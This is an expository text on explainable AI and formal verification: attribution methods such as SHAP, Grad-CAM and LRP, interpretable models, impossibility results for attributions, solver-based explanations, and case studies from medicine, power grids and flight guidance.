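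Some disagreement between explanation methods probably arises this way. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same output was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). Methods can also disagree because one is wrong, so disagreement alone does not show which explanation to trust.

None of the three accounts shows whether treatment would help. If a drug raises the patient's blood pressure, the model's estimate falls, but the underlying illness may remain just as dangerous. Sarpong and Commey warn that people often mistake a feature's contribution to a prediction for its causal effect, especially in high-stakes fields.

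Counterfactuals are particularly useful to people affected by a decision. Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) note in *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* that counterfactuals give a rejected loan applicant enough information to contest the decision or change the outcome, while deliberately revealing little about the model. They are therefore not enough for an assessor who has to judge the model as a whole.

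### Surrogate trees

To build a surrogate tree, a developer runs the opaque model on a set of inputs and trains a small decision tree to predict the model's outputs instead of the true outcomes. A simple formula gives the tree's fidelity:

fidelity = (number of inputs where tree and model agree) / (number of inputs)

A decision tree can match the model's alert decision for every patient by checking whether blood pressure is low and, if so, whether lactate is high. It doesn't show the different risks behind the "no alert" answers, though. A tree that checks only blood pressure would wrongly predict an alert for every patient with low blood pressure and normal lactate. If they make up 2% of patients, the tree still has a fidelity of 98%.

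A surrogate tree can give an assessor an overview of how a model makes decisions. Building one requires running the model once on each input and training a small tree. To use the tree safely, the assessor needs to know how often and where it disagrees with the model.

### Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

SHAP and LIME can treat a model as a sealed box, but two common ways of making heatmaps use the inside of a neural network. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works on networks that scan an image with filters. Each filter in the last scanning layer produces a feature map, a coarse grid that shows where the filter found its pattern. Grad-CAM has four steps:

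1. Choose an output y, such as the score for a disease, and compute how much it would change if each cell of each map increased slightly.
2. Average these changes over the Z cells of map k to get the map's weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ.
3. Multiply each map Aₖ by its weight and add the results.
4. Set negative totals to zero and stretch the grid over the image.

Suppose two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. In one cell their activations are 0.8 and 1.0, so the weighted total is 0.20 and the heatmap lights up there. In another cell the activations are 0.1 and 1.0, so the total is −0.15 and the heatmap stays blank there. A blank area may therefore contain evidence against the disease, which a doctor looking at the heatmap would not see.

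Grad-CAM takes little computation because it needs only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. It shows a developer roughly where the evidence for a diagnosis lies, which can reveal that a network relied on a label at the edge of an X-ray. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the heatmap is a grid of 14 by 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell is 16 pixels wide, so the heatmap cannot locate a very small lesion precisely.

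Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer, repeating this until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same at every layer. One rule that does this gives each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution:

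R(i←k) = R(k) × a(i)w(i,k) / Σₕ a(h)w(h,k)

R(k) is the amount that neuron k has to pass back, a(i) is the activation of neuron i, and w(i,k) is the weight of the connection between them.

The deterioration model could be a network with three hidden neurons. One responds to low blood pressure, one to high lactate, and one only to the combination. They add 0.20, 0.10 and 0.20 to a constant of 0.10. LRP excludes the constant and passes the other amounts back to the two findings. If both findings have equal weights in the combination neuron, each gets half of its 0.20. The totals are 0.30 for blood pressure and 0.20 for lactate, the same as the Shapley values.

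But the combination neuron could give blood pressure twice the weight of lactate and have a higher activation threshold, so that it still responds only when both findings are present. LRP then divides the neuron's 0.20 two to one, and the totals become 0.33 for blood pressure and 0.17 for lactate. The two networks give the same risk for every patient but get different explanations. This may help an engineer who wants to know how a signal travels through a particular network, but it is a drawback for an assessor who wants to know only how the outputs depend on the findings.

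Bach and colleagues define LRP by constraints that different algorithms can satisfy. One widely used variant adds a small number to the denominator, which prevents extreme shares when the contributions nearly cancel out. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies such a rule to images of tissue. Red pixels in the heatmaps support the classification and blue pixels contradict it, so a pathologist can see opposing evidence that Grad-CAM would leave out. LRP takes about as much computation as one backward pass, but it needs access to the network's weights, which a manufacturer may refuse to provide.

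### Concepts and prototypes

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. Fresz and colleagues note that a highlighted object could have mattered for its shape or its texture. Concept-based explanations are meant to name the feature, using words such as "striped" or "square-shaped".

To test whether a skin-cancer network responds to irregular borders, a developer collects images of lesions with and without them. The developer then finds the direction in the network's internal activity that best separates the two groups, and checks whether a small step in that direction raises the melanoma score. The result is the share of images for which the score rises. The main requirement is a set of example images for each concept. The method can confirm a suspected shortcut, such as relying on surgical ink, but it can't reveal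 one that nobody has thought of.

Concept bottleneck models first predict named concepts and then use them to predict the outcome, so users can correct a wrong concept. For example, a network might detect low blood pressure and high lactate from a patient's monitor and laboratory data, then look up the risk in the four-row table. If a nurse knows the lactate result came from another patient's sample, she can switch that finding off, and the predicted risk falls from 0.60 to 0.30, although she still can't see how the network detects the findings.

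A prototype network explains an image by comparing it with parts of training images. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes one that identifies birds. During training, the network selects typical parts for each species, such as a blue jay's head. It then compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and computes a score for each species:

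score = Σ weight × similarity to prototype

The user sees the matching parts and how similar they are. These similarities determine the score, so the explanation is part of the model's calculation. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, and a person may not be able to tell why two image parts count as alike. A doctor could use the matches to check whether a diagnosis rests on a relevant comparison, but she might have to guess which aspect of the images the network compared.

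### Models that people can read directly

A generalised additive model (GAM) keeps the features separate but allows their effects to be curves. Mumuni and Mumuni give the formula:

F(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Because each function depends on one feature, a developer can plot it and check it against what experts know. For example, the risk might stay flat across the normal range of blood pressure and rise steeply as pressure drops below that range. A doctor would notice at once if the curve showed the risk falling there instead.

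A purely additive model cannot reproduce the deterioration risks, because it has no term for the combination. A GA²M, a GAM with terms for pairs of features, can reproduce them exactly: a baseline of 0.10, plus 0.20 for low blood pressure, 0.10 for high lactate and a further 0.20 for both together. A reader can work out the Shapley values, the best linear fit and the counterfactuals from this formula.

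Other readable models consist of rules or points. Rudin describes CORELS, an algorithm that builds short lists of if-then rules. One such list predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. CORELS looks for the list that minimises:

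share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point. Testing every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS rules out most of them mathematically. It found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute. A related algorithm, RiskSLIM, produces scoring sheets like those doctors often use, in which the user adds up a few whole-number points.

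Reading these models takes almost no effort, but building a good one takes computing time and knowledge of the field. An assessor can see every rule the model will apply, including rules for cases that no test has covered.

### Rudin's argument against explaining opaque models

Rudin argues that developers should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones, because a separate explanation may not be faithful to the model. If the explanation agreed with the model everywhere, it could replace the model. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and users can't easily tell where. For example, an explanation that matches 90% of the model's outputs misrepresents the other 10%.

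The misleading bail rules hid a model's use of race, but an explanation can also wrongly suggest that a model uses race. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the tool of racial bias. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a formula that includes race may approximate the scores of a model that doesn't use it. The tick box in the hospital example gained its conditional value through the same kind of correlation. Rudin concludes that ProPublica had not shown which factors COMPAS used, and the manufacturer keeps them secret.

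COMPAS does not account for how serious the current charge is, so a judge has to consider this separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, whereas a readable model would show the omission. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. A rule list that needs only age, sex and earlier offences gives staff far fewer chances to make a mistake.

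A counterfactual can be exactly true because it makes a narrower claim than a surrogate that stands in for the whole model. In the hospital example, the alert does disappear without high lactate. The claim that explanations must be wrong applies to such surrogates, but not to all explanations. Rudin instead objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change may vary from person to person, and because they don't help a judge or doctor take account of facts outside the data.

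Rudin's case also depends on readable models being accurate enough, and she calls it a myth that models must give up accuracy to be readable. She criticises a widely known chart from DARPA, an American defence research agency, which shows accuracy falling as explainability rises but has no units and no data behind it.

Rudin uses the Rashomon set argument to give a mathematical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. The Rashomon set contains all models that predict nearly as well as the best one. Real data are limited, so many different models often fit them about equally well. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Rudin presents this as likely rather than certain and admits that the simple model may be hard to find. If "nearly as well" means within one percentage point of the best model's accuracy, a readable model in the set could also make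 1,000 more errors than the best model in 100,000 screenings.

Rudin accepts that readable models require more work from skilled analysts, and that companies can earn more from secret models. One proposal is to ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are, which would at least reveal the size of the trade-off in each case.

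### How much accuracy readable models lose

Rudin's evidence comes mainly from tables of data with meaningful features. On the Florida data, the three CORELS rules and COMPAS have similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. This is a modest test, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it may perform well below the best machine learning models. But Rudin also cites studies in which standard and interpretable learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well.

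The credit-scoring company FICO provided a stronger test in 2018, when it asked contestants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models performed just as well on these data, and Rudin and colleagues won one of the prizes with an additive model.

Readable models can even improve accuracy. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, using records from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team improved performance more by reading the models to find and correct errors in the data, and its most accurate models were simple. Comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset would not have shown this benefit.

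More recent results are mixed. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes GAMs as competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, but describes boosted decision trees as generally better than deep networks on tabular data. A boosted model adds up the outputs of many trees, often hundreds, so a person cannot read it like a single tree. A GAM that matches a neural network may therefore still perform worse than the best opaque model.

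*XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. In the developers' own tests, it matched XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, on two datasets and scored slightly lower on three. It also beat the older interpretable models on every dataset but one, where logistic regression, a simple linear method, did equally well. This suggests that the older models had been losing some accuracy.

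Opaque models have also improved recently. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) ranks prior-fitted transformers as the most accurate models for tables. These large networks learn from many artificial tables in advance and can then make predictions for a new table without retraining. They are still limited to smaller datasets and don't adapt well to interpretable modelling. Researchers are trying to combine these networks with interpretable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a pretrained network that produces the curves of a GAM in a single run.

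Even models classed as readable may be too complicated to understand. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the curves and contour plots of leading additive models are often so irregular that experts can't check them against what they know. Koike restricts each pair of features to a simple, smooth hill shape. On six benchmark datasets, the resulting models were about as accurate as standard GAMs and came close to GA²Ms. The trade-off between accuracy and readability therefore also exists among readable models, but it was small on these datasets.

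A readable rule can still be wrong. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents an additive model built from simple rules, warns that the rules may reflect bias or measurement errors, and that nobody should use them as diagnostic thresholds without expert checks. Experts can make these checks because the rules are readable.

For images, the evidence in favour of readable models is thinner. Rudin reports that prototype networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they came from, though harder to train. Selvaraju and colleagues found that a simpler restriction reduced accuracy. Class activation mapping, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, requires a particular network design, and adopting it raised the error rate on a standard image test from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM avoided this loss by leaving the network unchanged. Both comparisons are older than the pathology foundation models now in use, so they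 cannot show whether a prototype network would match a cancer classifier built on one.

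## What can be proved about explanations and models

Medical researchers seldom measure whether their explanations are faithful to the model, but mathematical proofs can answer part of that question without an experiment. A trained model and an explanation method are both exact calculations, so a proof about them can cover even inputs nobody has tested. Some proofs show that common explanations leave important questions about a model unanswered. Others show that a model, or a readable copy of it, always obeys a given rule.

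### What an attribution leaves open

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examine whether a user can infer from a feature attribution how the model would respond if one feature changed. For example, a developer checking for a possible shortcut might want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the predicted risk of disease. A loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower their chance of approval.

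Their theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions φ of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

Σ φⱼ = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

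The main theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user asks about. The type of model must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the current value with straight-line segments further away. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

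Suppose the hospital model from the previous section takes lactate as a number and ignores everything else. A patient has a level of 3, and the baseline is a healthy person with a level of 1. Here are three models the hospital might have:

| Model | Risk at 1 | Risk at 2 | Risk at 3 | Risk at 4 | Attribution at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
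| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 in every case. But if the patient's lactate rises to 4, the predicted risk goes up in model A, goes down in model B and stays the same in model C. Model B would be dangerous because it predicts a lower risk for a sicker patient, and the attribution doesn't show this. Adding more input features doesn't help, because linearity still gives lactate 0.20 as long as the model uses only lactate.

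The theorem puts this in terms of error rates. Suppose a user has some procedure for telling rising models from falling ones, using nothing but the attribution for one input. Its sensitivity is the chance that it recognises a rising model, and its specificity is the chance that it recognises a falling one, each taken for the worst model of that type. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

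A coin flip scores 0.5 on both measures, and always answering "rising" scores 1 on one and 0 on the other, so both strategies already reach this limit. No procedure can do better, because for any two behaviours near the input, there are two models that each show one of them but receive the same attribution. The user therefore has to give the same answer for both models.

This worst-case result doesn't mean that attributions usually mislead. To study average cases, Bilodeau and colleagues use one-feature models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from the standard bell curve. Take n = 2, an input of 1, and a baseline whose values average zero and whose squares average 0.6. The model's slope at the input is 2a − 1, so raising the feature raises the output if a is above 0.5. The attribution is 0.4a − 1, which is positive only if a is above 2.5. When a is between 0.5 and 2.5, as it is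 in about 30% of draws, the attribution is negative even though raising the feature would raise the output. For baselines of this kind, they prove that the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time.

They also tested real networks on eight standard table and image datasets, training ten networks for each. For 20 examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution predicted the change in output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. LIME and the model's plain slope could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The image test was harsher than normal use because it treated single pixels as features, whereas a person reading a heatmap looks for a bright patch over a watermark or an ink mark.

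Some researchers read attributions in the way the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on the measured survival benefit. A trial could drop a requirement on that basis and admit patients it should have protected.

Their remedy is to test the model directly by changing the feature, running the model again and looking at the output, as the skin-cancer researchers did with the ink. But even many runs cover only the values that somebody tried.

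### Irrelevant features with large Shapley values

A separate line of criticism uses logic to define when a feature matters. A set of a patient's features is sufficient for a model's output if fixing them at their actual values guarantees that output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is irreducible if dropping any one feature would break this guarantee. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible set and irrelevant otherwise.

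An invented tool that decides how many times a nurse visits a patient each night shows how this can conflict with Shapley values:

| Bedside monitor | Condition stable | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| No | No | 4 |

Shapley values can give zero to a relevant feature and a nonzero value to an irrelevant one. For a stable patient with a monitor, the monitor alone guarantees one visit, so it is relevant and her st
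able condition is irrelevant. Suppose all four kinds of patient are equally common and the average is 1.5 visits. Learning about the monitor first lowers the expected number from 1.5 to 1, while learning about it after her condition raises the number from 0.5 to 1. These changes cancel, so the monitor's Shapley value is zero. Learning first that she is stable lowers the expected number by 1, and learning it second changes nothing, so stability gets −0.5, the whole difference between her one visit and the average.

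*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for Boolean functions (those with only yes-or-no inputs and outputs), however many inputs the functions have. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives a decision tree with four features in which the only irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms. These values are exact, so better estimation would not fix the problem. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) finds the same problem in five small benchmark datasets, including mux6. Shapley values were less misleading on a sixth, parity5+5, because nearly all its features are relevant.

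Shapley values divide up the difference between an output and an average, so their defenders can reply that they were never meant to measure this kind of relevance. In the nurse example, a stable condition does lower the expected number of visits when nothing else is known. This is a good defence of the mathematics but a weaker one of how people use the values, because a nurse who sees −0.5 beside "stable" is likely to think that the patient would get more visits if her condition worsened, when in fact she would still get one.

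These examples don't show how often the problem occurs in large models trained on real data. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the distribution of such functions to later research. *Verifiable Feature Attributions*, which concerns medical images, notes that it is also difficult to establish whether a given attribution is correct for the model behind it.

### Explanations that come with a proof

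The irreducible sets can themselves serve as explanations. A formal explanation, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of features whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. The set is irreducible because removing any feature would lose the guarantee, but another formal explanation of the same output may contain fewer features.

To find one, a developer can use a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a list of constraints or proves that none exist. The procedure is short:

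1. Start with every feature fixed at the patient's value.
2. Release one feature and ask the solver for an input that agrees with the patient on the remaining fixed features but gets a different output.
3. If no such input exists, leave the feature free. If the solver finds one, fix the feature again.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

For example, let b and l be numbers from 0 to 1 that state how severe the patient's low blood pressure and high lactate are. A small network that matches the earlier table of risks is:

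risk = 0.10 + 0.20b + 0.10l + 0.20 × max(0, b + l − 1)

A patient with b = 1 and l = 0 has a risk of 0.30, below the alert threshold of 0.5. The solver first lets b vary and keeps l at 0. Since b cannot exceed 1, the last term stays at zero and the risk can't rise above 0.30. No value of b triggers an alert, so b stays free. The solver then lets l vary as well and finds that b = 1, l = 1 gives a risk of 0.60, so it fixes l at 0 again. The formal explanation is that normal lactate (l = 0) alone guarantees "no alert". This covers infinitely many values of b, more than any series of test runs could check.

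The explanation can depend on the order in which the procedure releases the findings. For a patient with neither finding, the procedure returns normal lactate if it releases blood pressure first, and normal blood pressure if it releases lactate first. Both explanations are correct, but a doctor who sees only one may not realise that the other would also have been enough.

Larger networks contain many terms like max(0, b + l − 1), one for each ReLU, a common type of neuron. A ReLU is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output that changes linearly with its input. The solver has to consider both cases unless it can rule one out, as it did above. With 50 undecided neurons, there are up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a thousand trillion. Solvers discard most of them without checking each one, but the worst case still grows exponentially. Images add to the work because the procedure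 requires one solver query per feature, and an image 224 pixels wide and high has 50,176 pixels. *VeriX* (2022) is an early attempt to produce verified explanations for deep neural networks despite these obstacles.

The condition "whatever the other features are" is also very strict, because it includes impossible patients, such as the one with low blood pressure and no tick in the nurse's box. The explanation may therefore need extra features that make no difference for any real patient. A developer can exclude impossible inputs or let the other features vary only slightly, but the guarantee then covers only inputs within those limits.

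A formal explanation also guarantees only that the model will give the same output. If the skin-cancer network had classified every inked lesion as a melanoma, the ink alone would have been a valid formal explanation. The proof would have identified the shortcut, but a person would still have had to recognise it as one.

### A cancer classifier turned into a Petri net

Large networks are difficult to verify, so some researchers convert them into simpler models and verify those instead. This approach combines explanation with verification. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021) reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and found that researchers mostly studied the two separately.

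Wiggerthale and Reich describe how Khan and colleagues (2024) combined the two in an attempt to prove the correctness of an opaque model that classifies tumours as malignant or benign. The researchers first used a synthetic dataset to derive a decision tree from the model. They then converted the tree into a coloured Petri net, a diagram in which tokens carrying data (their "colour") move between places through transitions. Finally, they searched the states that the net can reach and checked where the tokens ended up.

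A decision tree might test whether a tumour is larger than 3 cm and, if so, whether its edge is irregular. Each possible outcome becomes a transition that lets through only matching tokens. A token for a 5 cm tumour with an irregular edge can pass only through "larger than 3 cm" and then "irregular", and arrives at the place marked "malignant". If the tumour's known label is also "malignant", the check counts the decision as correct.

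Wiggerthale and Reich use "correct" here to mean only that the prediction matches the label. For the labelled tumours, the search therefore establishes agreement with the labels, which an ordinary accuracy test also measures. It can't establish that the tree will be right about a new patient, because her tumour has no label yet.

Wrong labels cause a further problem. If the label determines where a token should arrive, a coloured Petri net will count a wrong prediction as correct whenever the label is wrong in the same way. In *Improving the Correctness of Medical Diagnostics Based on Machine Learning*, Nauman, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) proposed these nets as a remedy for biased outputs and inaccurate labels in cancer prognosis, and reported large gains in accuracy. But correcting a label takes information from outside the net, such as a second biopsy.

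State search is more valuable when the property being checked doesn't depend on labels. It could show that every possible patient gets exactly one diagnosis, or that the tree never classifies a tumour over 3 cm with an irregular edge as benign. A doctor can judge whether such a rule is sensible, and the search can then check it on every path through the tree.

The approach also extends to models that combine many trees, such as random forests and boosted trees. pyRuleAnalyzer's *Formal Verification*, the documentation of a software tool, explains how to convert these models into hierarchical Petri nets, in which each tree becomes a reusable module and a higher level combines the modules. If a hospital makes decisions with the forest itself, a proof about an exact conversion also applies to the forest. Khan and colleagues' tree was only derived from their opaque model, so a proof about the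 tree doesn't automatically apply to the model.

### How much of a surrogate's proof carries over

Suppose a developer proves that a surrogate tree never calls a dangerous type of tumour benign, and finds that the tree and the opaque model agree on 97% of 10,000 cases. Wherever they agree, the model obeys the rule too. In the other 300 cases the proof gives no information, so the model may break the rule up to 300 times:

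share of cases in which the model breaks the rule ≤ 1 − fidelity

Whether 3% disagreement between the model and the tree is tolerable depends on how common the dangerous tumours are. If they also make up 3% of cases, the model could classify every one of them as benign and still agree with the tree on all other cases. The developer should therefore measure agreement separately for patients with these tumours.

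But to measure fidelity, she had to run the model on all 10,000 cases, so she could have checked each output against the rule and counted the actual violations instead of getting only an upper limit of 300. For these cases, the proof about the tree adds nothing to an ordinary test of the model. The tree may still be useful because reading it can suggest rules that nobody had thought to test.

Even if the tree and the model agree on all of 3,000 randomly chosen cases, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 0.1% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the sample is synthetic, that limit applies only to patients who resemble the synthetic ones.

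There are three ways to close the gap. The hospital can use the tree in place of the opaque model and accept any loss of accuracy. It can also run both and send the cases where they disagree to a doctor, which in this example is 3% of cases. Every diagnosis released without a doctor's review then obeys the rule. Or the developer can prove a limit on how much the surrogate's numerical output can differ from the model's.

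The linear fit to the hospital model, which is off by 0.05 in every case, shows how such a limit works. For a patient with both findings, the fit predicts 0.55, so the model's risk must be at least 0.50, which is enough for an alert. The fit's highest prediction for anyone else is 0.35, so the model's risk can't exceed 0.40, which is too low for one. All four decisions therefore follow from the fit and the limit on its error. An average error of 0.05 would not guarantee them, because the error in a single case could be much larger.

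### Security rules for a power grid

After a fault such as a short circuit, the voltage in a power grid has to recover within seconds or parts of the grid may lose power. Bi, Luo and Lu (2023), whose study Wiggerthale and Reich summarise, trained a neural network to predict whether the voltage would stay stable. They then pruned the network by removing less important parts, and approximated the pruned network with straight-line pieces. From these pieces they derived security rules and the boundaries between secure and insecure operation.

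Within each piece, the network's stability score is a simple sum. In an invented case with two inputs, it might be:

score = 4 − 3 × load + 2 × reserve

If a positive score means "stable", the grid counts as stable when three times the load is less than four plus twice the reserve. An operator can see from this that each extra unit of reserve allows two-thirds of a unit more load. The points where the score is zero form a line with two inputs, a plane with three, and with more than three a hyperplane, which is the same kind of flat boundary in a larger space.

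A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so exact rules for it exist even before pruning, but there are usually far too many to read. Pruning makes the list manageable but may change some predictions, so rules from the pruned network are exact for that network and only approximate for the original. If the grid operator installs the pruned network or the rules themselves, the rules describe the installed system exactly.

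Other researchers have taken similar approaches. *Rule extraction for voltage security margin estimation* uses networks whose trained parameters translate into rules about features that engineers selected in advance. Operators can then delete unimportant features or add new ones. *Enhanced oblique decision tree enabled policy extraction* starts with a controller that learned by trial and error when to disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid from a voltage collapse. It then builds a decision tree from records of the controller's decisions. Each test in the tree can combine several measurements, like the boundary above. In the case study, the tree performed better than the controller. If that result holds up, a grid operator has little reason to keep the opaque controller and could use the tree instead, so anything proved about the tree would apply to the system in use.

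These rules can be no more correct than the data behind them. If the simulations left out a certain kind of fault, a rule may classify an insecure grid as secure, and proving that the network follows the rule would not reveal the error.

### Missing situations in a flight-guidance model

The other verification study that Wiggerthale and Reich cite, *Collaborative Functional Design Using Explainable Machine Learning (X-ML)* by Sherry, Baldo and colleagues (2020), deals mainly with gaps in the data. It proposes turning a learned flight-guidance system into a table that engineers can analyse and simulate. In a case study, the researchers trained a readable model on data from simulated flights of a planned NASA supersonic airliner. The data covered about 18,000 guidance situations, including rare ones such as an engine failure. The researchers increased the set to about 26,000 to give the rare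 events more weight.

The model chose among 13 possible outputs and made no mistakes on 2,602 test cases, but it was incomplete. Sherry and colleagues found three kinds of gap in this model and in another for collision avoidance: missing necessary inputs, combinations of inputs that never appeared, and situations with no correct behaviour assigned to them. The test could not reveal these gaps because the test cases presumably came from the same simulated flights as the training data.

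Such gaps are likely because the problem is so large. The part of the system that selects targets and control modes has about 150 inputs with an average of three states each, which allows roughly 3¹⁵⁰ combinations, a 72-digit number. Many of these are impossible or call for the same behaviour, but 26,000 examples are too few to determine which.

Sherry and colleagues therefore convert the model into a situation-goal-behaviour table. A situation is a combination of input states, and a behaviour is a combination of functions that the aircraft carries out. Two of the inputs are the landing gear, which is up or down, and the aircraft's altitude, which is more than 250 feet below a reference altitude, within 250 feet of it, or more than 250 feet above it. Together they give six situations. If the training flights never included an aircraft more than 250 feet above the reference altitude with its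 gear down, the table covers only five. A completeness check finds the missing situation, and engineers decide what the aircraft should do in it. A consistency check looks for situations that appear twice, which could lead to contradictory commands.

Software then generates the flight code from the completed table. Because the aircraft follows the table itself, not a model that the table approximates, the proof applies fully to the working system. Operators can also use the table to see what the system is doing and which situation led to it.

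The checks can't detect that an input is missing from the table. A table with no column for ice on the wings can pass both checks and still give the wrong command in icy conditions. To find missing inputs, Sherry and colleagues rely on engineers who work through scenarios and possible hazards. The checks also can't establish that a behaviour is appropriate, only that the table contains a behaviour for each listed situation.

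### Deriving an approved range

Engineers can define an approved range by listing every situation and approving a behaviour for each, as in the flight table. Models with continuous measurements need another method, because nobody can list all the values. Wiggerthale and Reich suggest starting from the situations in which a model was uncertain or wrong during realistic trials. After retraining the model, developers would build a local surrogate for each of these situations, examine it with formal methods, and use the results to state where the model is safe.

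This plan inherits the weakness of surrogates. A proof about a local surrogate supports an approved range only if the developer also has a limit on its error throughout that range. For a small enough model, it is simpler to leave out the surrogate and have the solver examine the model itself:

1. Write down a rule that the output must obey.
2. Choose a range for each input.
3. Ask the solver for an input within these ranges that breaks the rule.
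4. If there is none, approve the ranges. Otherwise, narrow or divide them and try again.

Suppose doctors want the small network above to raise an alert whenever blood pressure and lactate are both severely abnormal. They first define "severely abnormal" as b and l of at least 0.8, but the solver finds a counterexample at b = 0.8 and l = 0.8, where the risk is only 0.46. They then raise both limits to 0.9. The risk never falls as either finding becomes more severe, so its lowest value in this range is 0.53, at b = 0.9 and l = 0.9, and the rule holds throughout the range.

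The hospital can approve the network for patients in the smaller range and have a doctor judge those between 0.8 and 0.9, or it can retrain the network to cover them too. Either way, it knows which patients the proof covers before it uses the network. It also has to allow for measurement errors. If each severity can be off by 0.03, a recorded value of 0.9 may really be 0.87. The risk at b = 0.87 and l = 0.87 is just above 0.50, so the alert would hold despite an error of this size, but not one of 0.05.

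Often experts know the right answer for individual cases, but nobody can write down a rule for a whole range of inputs. The developer can then use the solver to compute how far the inputs can move from a correctly classified case before the output changes. This gives a zone around each such case in which the output is provably constant, and the zones together form the approved range. To be safe, the correct answer must also stay the same throughout each zone. The solver can't check this, so it requires medical or engineering judgement.

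This judgement is especially hard to apply to camera images. A developer may be able to prove that a pedestrian detector gives the same output when every pixel in a photograph becomes slightly brighter or darker. But reflective strips on a dummy's arms and legs change some pixels a great deal, so the proof would probably not cover a photograph with the strips added.

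## Case reports of faults found and repaired

A solver can check a model only against written rules, and some dangerous faults break none of them because nobody expected those faults. Researchers have found several such faults by studying explanations that made no sense to an expert. A case report is most useful if it covers everything from the first suspicion to the repaired model, with measurements before and after, but some reports stop before the repair.

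### Asthma in a pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an area under the curve of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why the researchers still decided not to try the neural networks on patients.

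The project had also tested a program that learns if-then rules, and one of the rules it learned was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the data, because doctors usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home, putting them in much greater danger.

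The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to remove it, such as deleting the asthma feature or retraining without asthma patients, but they worried that they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get especially intensive care, and a network could have learned to treat pregnancy as protective. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had the same fault but let the researchers see and change the weight on asthma.

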